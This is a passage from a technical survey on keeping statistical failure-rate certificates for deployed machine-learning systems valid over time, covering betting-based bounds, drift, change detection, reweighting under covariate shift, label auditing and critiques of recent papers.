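Suppose instead that the operator learns of the change as it happens and restarts at once. If the new bound uses all of δ, the certificate for the last 1,000 uses is 12.5%. This figure is not valid if the operator chooses the starting point later, in response to the failures that followed it. The operator can allow for any such choice by dividing δ among all possible starting points. For a starting point after use 9,000, this adds 18 nats and raises the certificate to 17.3%. If starting points are allowed only after every hundredth use, the addition is 9 nats and the certificate is 15.3%.

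*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) also computes risk certificates from windows, using Hoeffding's inequality with δ divided among the possible sample sizes. Its proof assumes that the losses in a window are independent and have the same mean. The martingale form of the inequality would remove this assumption, but the certificate would then bound only the average risk over the window.

Bounding the current risk from a window's average requires a limit on the drift inside the window. A lemma in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) bounds the error in estimating the current mean by a sampling margin plus twice the largest difference between means in the window. The difference is counted once for the gap between the average and the current mean, and once for the effect of drift on the estimated variance.

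For failure scores, a simpler calculation shows how to choose the window. If the risk moves by at most v per use, the current risk exceeds the average over m uses by at most about vm/2. With a sampling margin of a/√m, the total is smallest at

m = (a/v)^(2/3), where it equals 1.5 · a^(2/3) · v^(1/3).

At a failure rate near 2% and 95% confidence, a is about 0.35. If the risk can move by one percentage point per 10,000 uses, the best window has about 4,900 uses and the total margin is 0.74 percentage points, which more data cannot reduce. If the drift can be ten times faster, the best window has about 1,060 uses and the margin is 1.6 points. The operator has to assume a value for v, and a sudden jump like the one in the example violates that assumption if v is small.

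### Testing for a harmful rise in risk

A system may receive quite different requests without failing more often, so an alarm for every change in the inputs would often be useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test only whether the risk has risen by more than a chosen tolerance.

One monitoring method computes an upper limit on the old risk from a labelled test set, and a time-uniform lower limit on the average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. If the two limits' failure probabilities sum to δ, and the average risk never exceeds the old risk plus the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ.

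Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classification problem in which the share of one class rose from 25% to 85%, by 10 points after every 200 cases. They set the tolerance at 5 points. Of the lower limits they compared, only an empirical Bernstein limit of the kind described above was valid here, and the test consistently detected the rise. When the data came from a fixed distribution, a betting limit was also valid, but it was generally tighter only in small samples.

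They also tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. A small network trained on clean handwritten digits received images in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points. Over 50 runs per setting, only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest corruption to a human. A second system gave each photograph a set of candidate labels meant to miss the true label at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

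The test needs true labels, though they may arrive late. It also reacts slowly because it relies on the running average. In the drift example, if the operator knows that the old failure rate was 1% and tolerates one more percentage point, the average takes 1,125 uses after the change to pass 2%. With a failure probability of 0.025, the lower limit typically passes 2% about 1,600 uses after the change, and by then the system has failed about 160 times since the change. A test started at the change would need only about 44 uses.

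Other methods use such tests to adjust a system while it runs. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) keeps a separate betting process for each candidate setting, such as a decision threshold, and signals when a setting is in danger of exceeding its risk limit. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) chooses when a language model that uses less compute may answer in place of one that reasons at length. For drifting data, it gives each candidate threshold a prior weight ν and requires the evidence to reach 1/(αν) instead of 1/α, where α is the permitted error probability. With 100 equally weighted thresholds, this raises the log of the required evidence by 4.6 nats. The version for drifting data is usually less efficient, according to the paper.

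### Detecting the change itself

An operator who doesn't know when a change will come can start a new test before every use. In betting terms, a new bettor joins with £1 before each use, and all the bettors bet against the claim that the failure rate is at most 2%. As long as the claim is true, the expected total after t uses is at most £t, the amount the bettors have brought in. The same holds at a stopping time, so if the operator sounds the alarm when the total reaches £100,000, the expected number of uses before a false alarm is at least 100,000.

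Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop this idea for a wide range of data. An e-detector is a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected stopping time, as long as no change has occurred. The bettors' total is one example. If all bettors multiply their money by the same factor on each use, the operator only has to store one number:

new total = (old total + 1) × factor.

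A bettor who bets on a failure rate of 10% multiplies their money by 5 after a failure and by 0.92 otherwise. If the true rate is 10%, the bettor gains 0.084 nats per use on average. Reaching £100,000 takes 11.5 nats, so the alarm typically sounds about 140 uses after the change.

If the rate rises only to 4%, the same bettor loses money on average and may never raise the alarm. A bettor designed for 4% would need about 1,450 uses. Averaging the two detectors loses at most log 2 nats relative to either one, so the delays are about 145 uses for the larger rise and 1,540 for the rise to 4%. Shin and colleagues recommend such mixtures and point out that the best length for a sliding window depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

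Their main illustration tracks the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, without assuming that the games are independent. The detector, which guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, signaled an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

This guarantee is weaker than one from a single test. A false alarm may eventually occur with probability 1, and the guarantee only puts a lower limit on the average time before it. Keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most δ slows detection, because tests that start later must then use smaller shares of δ.

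*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) compares a confidence sequence that runs forwards from the first observation with others that run backwards from the latest one. If two of them have no value in common, either the mean has changed or one of them is wrong. When the paper applies this method to harmful shifts in a model's risk, the expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

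The operator can validly restart the certificate when an alarm occurs, because the alarm depends only on data seen so far, but the alarm does not measure how high the new failure rate is. Suppose the operator assigns δ/2 to the original bound and δ/6 to the restarted one. In the example, the certificate is 1.3% before the change. If the alarm comes 140 uses after the change, the certificate at 10,000 uses is 13.5%, slightly better than the 14.1% from the blocks.

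### Reweighting old data

A restart discards the old cases, which leaves little data if new labels are scarce. The operator can reweight the old cases instead under covariate shift, the assumption that the mix of inputs may change but the failure probability for any given input stays the same. Each old case is weighted by the density ratio, which is the probability of its input in the new data divided by its probability in the old data.

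For example, suppose a system fails on 1% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones. If hard requests rise from 5% to 50% of the total, the failure rate rises from 1.45% to 5.5%. Weighting each old hard request by 10 and each old easy one by 0.53 makes the average weighted loss 5.5%. Because 5% of the old cases then carry half the weight, 10,000 old cases are equivalent to only about 1,900 equally weighted ones. Weighting cannot make up for kinds of request missing from the old data, just as it cannot make up for actions that a logging policy never takes.

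Density ratios are usually unknown. In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Paulo Enabe and Rodrigo Provasi estimate them with a neural network and apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the weighted losses. The network has to be trained on separate data. They split the error into two terms:

target risk − weighted empirical risk = bias from wrong weights + sampling error.

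The PAC-Bayes bound limits only the sampling error. To make it hold at all times, Enabe and Provasi divide the sample sizes into epochs that double in length, divide δ among the epochs, and divide each epoch's share equally among its sample sizes. They describe the extra width as of order √(log log t). But their theorem doesn't use Ville's inequality inside an epoch, so its extra term grows like 2 log t. If monitoring starts at 100 observations, the extra term at 10,000 observations is 13.6 nats, compared with 13.8 for an ordinary union bound over the same sample sizes.

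The weights increase this added margin, because the theorem requires weighted losses between 0 and 1. In their experiments on real data, Enabe and Provasi cap the weights at 5 and divide the losses by 5, which multiplies the margin by 5. With 10,000 observations and a posterior 5 nats from the prior, the theorem's square-root formula then gives a margin of 20 percentage points, compared with 15 for a single planned look. The experiments use a tighter kl form of the bound.

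The cap can make the certificate too low, just as clipping weighted failures can. In the example with hard requests, cutting their weight from 10 to 5 lowers the average weighted loss from 5.5% to 3.0%.

The bound on the bias depends on the average squared difference between the estimated and true density ratios, which an operator cannot compute without knowing the true ratio. Enabe and Provasi could compute it in a synthetic test with one normally distributed input. An unconstrained network matched every average they checked, yet the root-mean-square error of its weights was 0.127, above their target of 0.05. Extra constraints reduced the error to 0.080. If the old failure rate were 2%, this error would still allow a bias of up to 1.1 percentage points.

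The tests on real data used a bank's marketing records, split once by date, and census data from five pairs of US states, with ten runs for each split or pair. The table shows how often a nominal 95% bound was above the error rate measured on held-out target data.

| Old data → new data | Change in the share of positive labels | Bound at one sample size | Anytime bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank records, earlier → later months | 42 points | 0% | 2.5% |
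| California → South Dakota | 14 points | 30% | 76.7% |
| Florida → Alaska | 6 points | 40% | 100% |
| Three other state pairs | Little or none | 100% | 100% |

Enabe and Provasi set a target of 90% for the median over the six splits. The anytime bound meets it, but the median does not show that the bound almost always failed on the bank records. The percentages for the anytime bound also count each run and sample size separately, whereas a guarantee for all times concerns the share of runs in which the bound never fails. That share cannot be higher than the reported percentages.

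They attribute the failures to violations of the covariate-shift assumption, because coverage fell as the change in labels grew. This is plausible for the bank records, where the share of positive labels rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. But that share can also change under pure covariate shift, if inputs that usually have positive labels become more common. In that case, poor weights and the cap could have contributed to the failures.

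The reweighting worked better as a training method. It reduced the target error on four of the five state pairs, by a relative 1.4% to 5.9%. The unknown bias remains decisive for a certificate. Unlabelled new inputs can reveal some errors in the weights, but only labels can show that the same inputs now lead to more failures. An operator with enough new labels to measure this can certify the new failure rate directly from them. The theorem also assumes one fixed source and one fixed target, and extending it to continuing drift in either is left to future work.

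### What a claim about the next period must assume

Past data alone cannot give an informative upper limit on the probability that the next use fails. Any history could be followed by drift that makes the next use certain to fail. The certificate is computed from the history, so it is the same whether or not this drift occurs. A limit that holds with 95% probability under every kind of drift must therefore be 100% at least 95% of the time.

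A limit on the speed of drift is one assumption that rules out such worlds. If the risk moves by at most v per use, the average over the next n uses exceeds the average over the last m by at most v(m + n)/2. For example, if the risk drifts by at most one percentage point per 10,000 uses, the window covers 4,900 uses and the next period covers 10,000, the operator has to add about 0.75 points to the window's certificate.

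*Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) studies decisions based on drifting data. It similarly assumes limits on how far the next period's distribution can be from each earlier one, and uses them to derive the best weights for past observations. Its guarantees do not apply directly if the limits hold only with high probability. The paper suggests tuning the limits to the quality of the resulting decisions. This can work well in practice, but limits fitted to past drift do not cover new kinds of change.

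## Can a failure-rate certificate be kept current throughout deployment?

An operator can update a certificate after every use, and the calculation takes only a few lines of code. Getting reliable labels is harder, and certifying a very low failure rate takes thousands of uses even if none of them fail.

### The procedure

The operator first defines failure precisely enough that two people grading the same output would usually agree. The definition should include a deadline, such as "the customer reports a wrong charge within 30 days". Before the first use, the operator fixes δ, the prior, the scale parameter λ and the failure rates at which to act. The operator then logs every use in order, labels the outcomes, recomputes the bound and acts when it crosses one of those rates. Each step relies on a different assumption.

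| Step | Assumption | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Define failure | The score captures the harm that matters | Users and outside reviewers, by grading some outputs themselves |
| Fix δ, the prior and λ | None of them depends on the deployment data | Anyone, if the operator publishes a dated record; for a prior learned from data, someone with access to the training records |
| Log every use | No uses are missing | An auditor with an independent count, such as billing records |
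| Label the outcomes | The labels are correct | A second grader, on a random sample |
| Update the bound | The conditions of the chosen theorem hold | Anyone with the log can repeat the arithmetic; data can refute a constant risk but never confirm it |
| Act on the result | The next period will resemble the past | Nobody, in advance |

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) gives an example of the dated record. Xu registered the time windows, the tolerance and the hypotheses before downloading loan-level data to test monitors for mortgage models. The paper's main one-sided test differs from the registered one, but Xu discloses this and reports both.

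Suppose the operator wants to widen access to a system once its certified failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and to withdraw it if the rate is clearly higher. The second decision needs its own bettor, who stakes 0.9% of their money on failure at each use, at fair odds for a rate of 1 in 1,000. A success loses the stake, and a failure multiplies the bettor's money by about 10. The money passes £20 if the second failure comes within the first 179 uses. With δ = 0.05 for each decision, the chance that either is wrong is at most 10%.

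A certificate, once issued, remains valid for the period it covers. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) demonstrates this with a bettor who tests whether an AI agent succeeds on more than 80% of its missions. The bettor's money passed £20 at mission 14, and a later run of 340 consecutive failures reduced it to almost nothing. The certificate still stood, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching £20. The paper warns that some implementations wrongly recompute the certificate from the current amount. In 8,000 simulated streams with a true success rate of exactly 80%, at most 4.71% ever received a certificate, below the permitted 5%. An operator who acted on the agent's certificate after the 340 failures would still be making a serious mistake, so the procedure also needs a test for recent changes in risk.

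### How many uses without a failure?

If a system fails on a share q of its uses, the probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. A fixed-time test of one fixed model rules out q when this probability is at most δ, which requires

n ≥ log(1/δ)/(−log(1 − q)).

For q = 1/1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,995 uses. A handy approximation is 3/q.

For a system that has never failed, the time-uniform bound in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* requires

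−n log(1 − q) ≥ KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) + log Gₙ,

where log Gₙ is again the bettor's regret, about ½ log(πn). With one fixed model, the KL divergence is zero and the answer is 8,062 uses. At that point the right-hand side is 8.1 nats, of which 3.0 come from δ and 5.1 from the regret. With a KL divergence of 5 nats, the answer is 13,310.

The regret is large because the bettor prepares for every possible failure rate. Suppose a bettor instead stakes everything on no failure. Against a claim of q, each success multiplies their money by 1/(1 − q), so they reach £20 after 2,995 uses, exactly the fixed-time figure. Checking after every use doesn't raise this number, because the money only rises until the first failure and stays at zero afterwards. But a single failure within those 2,995 uses leaves the bettor with nothing, and they can then never certify the target. Even a system with a true failure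 rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target, has a 26% chance of failing in that period.

A bettor can avoid losing everything by staking a little on failure. To test a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, they could act as if the true rate were a tenth of that and put 0.01% of their money on failure. A failure then leaves them with a tenth of their money instead of nothing. This strategy gives the earlier bound with λ fixed at about 2.3, so it also limits the average conditional risk if the risk changes.

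| Bound, with δ = 0.05 | Valid at | Below 1 in 1,000, no failures | Below 1 in 1,000, one failure | Below 1 in 100,000, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, one fixed model | One planned sample size | 2,995 | 4,742 | 299,572 |
| Everything on no failure | All times | 2,995 | Never, if the failure comes first | 299,572 |
| Stake for a tenth of the claimed rate | All times | 3,327 | 5,885 | 332,858 |
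| Betting bound, one fixed model | All times | 8,062 | 11,700 | 1.05 million |
| Betting bound, KL divergence of 5 nats | All times | 13,310 | 17,300 | 1.57 million |

At 10,000 uses a day, the last column corresponds to about 30 days for the fixed-time bound, 105 for the betting bound and 157 with the 5 nats. At 100 uses a day, even the shortest period would be more than eight years.

The fixed stake works well only if the guess behind it is roughly right. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the fixed stake takes about 4,500 uses on average to certify a rate below 1 in 1,000, while the betting bound takes about 12,400. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the fixed-stake bettor loses money on average and may never certify the target, while the betting bound certifies it after about 59,000 uses. If the risk is constant, an operator can split the £1 evenly between the two strategies. This adds at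 most log 2 nats to either strategy's requirement, and a system without failures then needs about 4,100 uses.

Bounds based only on the range of the losses are impractical at such low rates. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly samples a language model's answers to one prompt and stops when a stitched Hoeffding bound shows whether the violation rate is acceptable. The bound's margin after n samples is √(log(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)), which takes about 3.4 million samples to fall to 1 in 1,000, even if no answer violates the rules. The true requirement is slightly higher, because the printed margin gives the kth doubling period a share of δ proportional to 1/k, and these shares add up to more than δ.

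### One fixed model or a choice among several

The operator needs PAC-Bayes when using the same outcomes to choose a model and to certify it. If the model is fixed in advance, or each version in a series is chosen before the outcomes used to score it, a plain confidence sequence provides the certificate without a prior.

Choosing among 148 candidates adds 5 nats, which raises the requirement by about 5,250 uses. An operator with 13,310 scored uses could therefore get the same result by choosing a model on the first 5,250 and certifying it on the rest with a plain confidence sequence. PAC-Bayes is preferable if a good choice needs more than 5,250 uses, or if the operator wants to keep switching models. Fixing the stake in advance also reduces the requirement. With the stake set for a tenth of the claimed rate, certifying one of the 148 candidates takes about 8,900 uses without a failure.

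For a short list of candidates, multiple testing is a simpler alternative. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses it to decide when a reasoning model may stop thinking early. If a candidate rule loses k of n calibration questions, the paper computes the probability of at most k losses when the true risk equals the permitted limit, and certifies the rule if this probability is small enough. It arranges the tests so that the chance of certifying any unsafe rule stays below δ. If the candidates have a natural order, such as thresholds from strict to lenient, an operator can test them in that order at the full level δ and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction for the number of candidates, but a single unlucky result early in the list prevents every later candidate from being certified. The tests also assume a fixed number of calibration questions, unless the operator uses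 time-uniform tests instead.

### Missing, late and wrong labels

Few operators can label every use, but they can audit a random sample. Suppose the operator audits each use with probability 1%, by a random draw that neither depends on the outcome nor affects the system's behaviour. Drawing after the system has produced its output is the safest way to ensure this. The operator scores each use as 1 if it is audited and found to be a failure, and as 0 otherwise. The chance of a 1 is a hundredth of the failure probability, so certifying a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 means certifying a rate of audited failures below 1 in 100,000. According to the last column of the table, the fixed-stake bettor needs 332,858 uses to do this, of which about 3,330 are audited. Auditing thus requires about as many labels as labelling every use, but takes about 100 times as long. If the operator audits suspicious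 cases more often, each audited case needs a weight, as with logged actions.

Missing labels are harmless only if they are unrelated to the outcome. Users may abandon a system after a failure without reporting it, so failures may be more common among the missing cases. The safe approach is to count every missing label as a failure. In the fixed-stake bound, each missing label then adds about 2,560 to the number of uses needed to certify a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If more than 1 in 1,000 labels stay missing, the operator cannot meet that target in the long run without tracing the missing outcomes.

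Late labels cause a similar bias if failures take longer to surface than successes. Suppose a system handles 500 uses a day and complaints arrive after 30 days. An operator who counts each use as a success until someone complains would see no failures in the latest 15,000 uses, however bad the system is. Those apparent successes are more than enough to "certify" a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even with a KL divergence of 5 nats. Counting a use as a success only after its reporting deadline has passed removes this bias, but the certificate is then always 30 days behind. For an upper limit on the failure rate, the operator may enter failures as soon as they are known, because this can only raise the limit. If the stake varies between cases, each case's stake must not depend on its own label, even if that label arrives before those of earlier cases.

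Graders also make mistakes. If a grader catches a share s of the failures, the true failure rate is at most the flagged rate divided by s. With s = 80%, the operator has to certify a flagged rate below 1 in 1,250 to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which raises the fixed-time requirement from 2,995 to 3,744 uses. The operator also has to establish s. A grader who catches all of 50 known failures has a catch rate of at least 94%, with 95% confidence, if those failures are typical of the ones in deployment. The operator has to set aside part of δ for this second bound. False alarms raise the flagged rate. A grader who wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good outputs makes it impossible to certify a rate below 1 in 1,000, so someone has to recheck the flagged cases.

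An automated grader can label every use, and the operator can correct its errors with a smaller number of careful labels. Prediction-powered inference does this by adding the average correction on the carefully labelled cases to the average automated score. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this method to track a deployed model's average risk so far and to raise an alarm when it exceeds the old risk by too much. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library with such a monitor. Its tests use 250 simulated runs per scenario and include a naive monitor that computes a new interval for each batch, which is not valid when results are checked repeatedly.

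The library's monitors are asymptotic, so their guarantees are large-sample approximations, which are least reliable when there are very few failures. An automated grader cannot remove the need for careful labels either. If it could be missing failures anywhere among the outputs it approves, ruling out a missed-failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still takes about 3,000 careful labels that reveal no missed failures.

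### Three recent applications

Recent papers apply parts of this theory to machine learning systems, but only one of the following three uses PAC-Bayes.

| Work | What it aims to limit | PAC-Bayes | How it covers all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, January 2026 | Loss from letting a cheaper model answer | No | Betting and Ville's inequality |
| *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, February 2026 | Share of outcomes outside a prediction set | No | Mainly a union bound over times |
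| *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, 2025 | Error rate among answered questions | Yes | Ville's inequality, for early stopping only |

*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* comes closest to the procedure above. A fast model answers each question and reports its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a slower "thinking" model answers instead. The system can tell whether a fast answer was good enough only by running the slower model, so it also runs that model on a random share of the confident answers and weights the results to account for the sampling. For each candidate threshold, a bettor bets that the loss is below the tolerance. The system adopts a threshold once the bettors for that threshold and all stricter ones have enough money. The method caps every bet slightly below the amount that could ruin the bettor.

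The experiments replayed benchmark questions as a stream, using two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. On a mixture of two benchmarks, with a tolerance of 8% and 90% confidence, the system sent 19% of the questions to the slower model and used 59% of the tokens that the slower model would have needed to answer them all. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the figures were 47% and 78%. A version based on Hoeffding's inequality used the slower model for almost every question. The loss measures disagreement with the slower model, so the guarantee does not cover errors that both models make. For drifting data, the paper proves a guarantee for a more cautious rule but recommends the original one in practice, because it also kept the loss within the tolerance in the experiments.

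Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, construct sets of plausible outcomes that should contain the true outcome at least, say, 90% of the time, no matter when the analyst stops. The PAC version is a failure-rate certificate if a failure means that the set misses the outcome. For independent data from one source, the miss rate stays within the limit at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Most of the theorems divide the permitted error among sample sizes, giving more to those at which the analyst expects to stop. One theorem instead uses an existing confidence sequence for quantiles.

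In 100 simulated streams of 100,000 observations, the lowest coverage of ordinary conformal sets with a 90% target averaged 83.8%. For the new conformal sets, it averaged 89.0%. The shortfall may come from a sign error in the proof, which makes a correction for skewness narrow the sets at coverage levels above 50% when it should widen them. The PAC version does not use this correction. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla also tested both versions on 4,601 emails classified as spam or not spam. Coverage held up over time, but the sets contained both labels more often than ordinary conformal sets did, and a set with both labels is useless.

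*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* presents a method for deciding whether a language model should answer or abstain. Each word fragment gets a "lift" score, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for the fragment and that of a simpler "skeleton" baseline, clipped to between 0 and 12. The system answers if the average lift exceeds a threshold computed from 500 calibration samples. Across eight data sets, it answered 77.0% of the questions at a target error rate of 2%, compared with 67.0% for the best alternative. On a set of 100 biomedical questions chosen for being dangerous, it blocked 96% of the errors.

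The paper's PAC-Bayes theorem limits the average lift, not the error rate. The threshold formula doesn't include the target error rate or which calibration answers were correct. A confidently wrong model could have the same lifts as a correct one, so the theorem cannot guarantee an error rate of 2%. In the experiments, the thresholds came from validation data, and the 2% is an observed result. For comparison, if a fixed threshold accepted 385 of 500 labelled answers and 8 of those were wrong, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 3.7%.

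*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) shows how to test the error rate directly. If the permitted rate is 2%, an abstention scores 0, a correct answer −0.02 and a wrong answer 0.98. The average score is negative only if fewer than 2% of the answers are wrong, and a betting test can accumulate evidence of this as outcomes arrive. The paper's guarantee against false certification assumes that once a threshold becomes safe, it stays safe until the next scheduled restart. Drift before the restart can break this assumption.

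### Has anyone done this on a live system?

There seems to be no published account of a PAC-Bayes certificate kept current on a live system, though companies may run such monitors without describing them. Netflix has come closest, using time-uniform methods that are not PAC-Bayes. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe its "canary tests", in which a small share of users receives a new software version while a comparison group runs a copy of the old one. Developers had been repeating fixed-sample tests during these trials to catch faults early, which raised the false alarm rate. The paper's sequential tests compare the full distributions of a measurement, such as the delay before a video starts, and remain valid after every observation. They also stop after a known maximum number of observations if any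 difference is too small to matter. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that Netflix and other large technology companies have successfully used sequential tests to reduce the risk of software releases. Canary tests show whether a new version is worse than the old one, but they do not certify how often either fails.

Xu's study of mortgage models covers a much longer period, but it replays historical records. Xu follows 1.3 million loans from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac through 2025 and tests whether a model's scores still predict which borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, so a simple count of early repayments could raise an alarm even though the scores rank borrowers as well as before. Xu therefore tests the number of early repayments separately from whether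 the scores predict which loans are repaid early. Between 2004 and 2015, the monitor for the number raised an alarm for all six model histories, while the main test of the scores did so for only one. An alarm about the number calls for adjusting the predicted level, while an alarm about the scores calls for reviewing the model itself.
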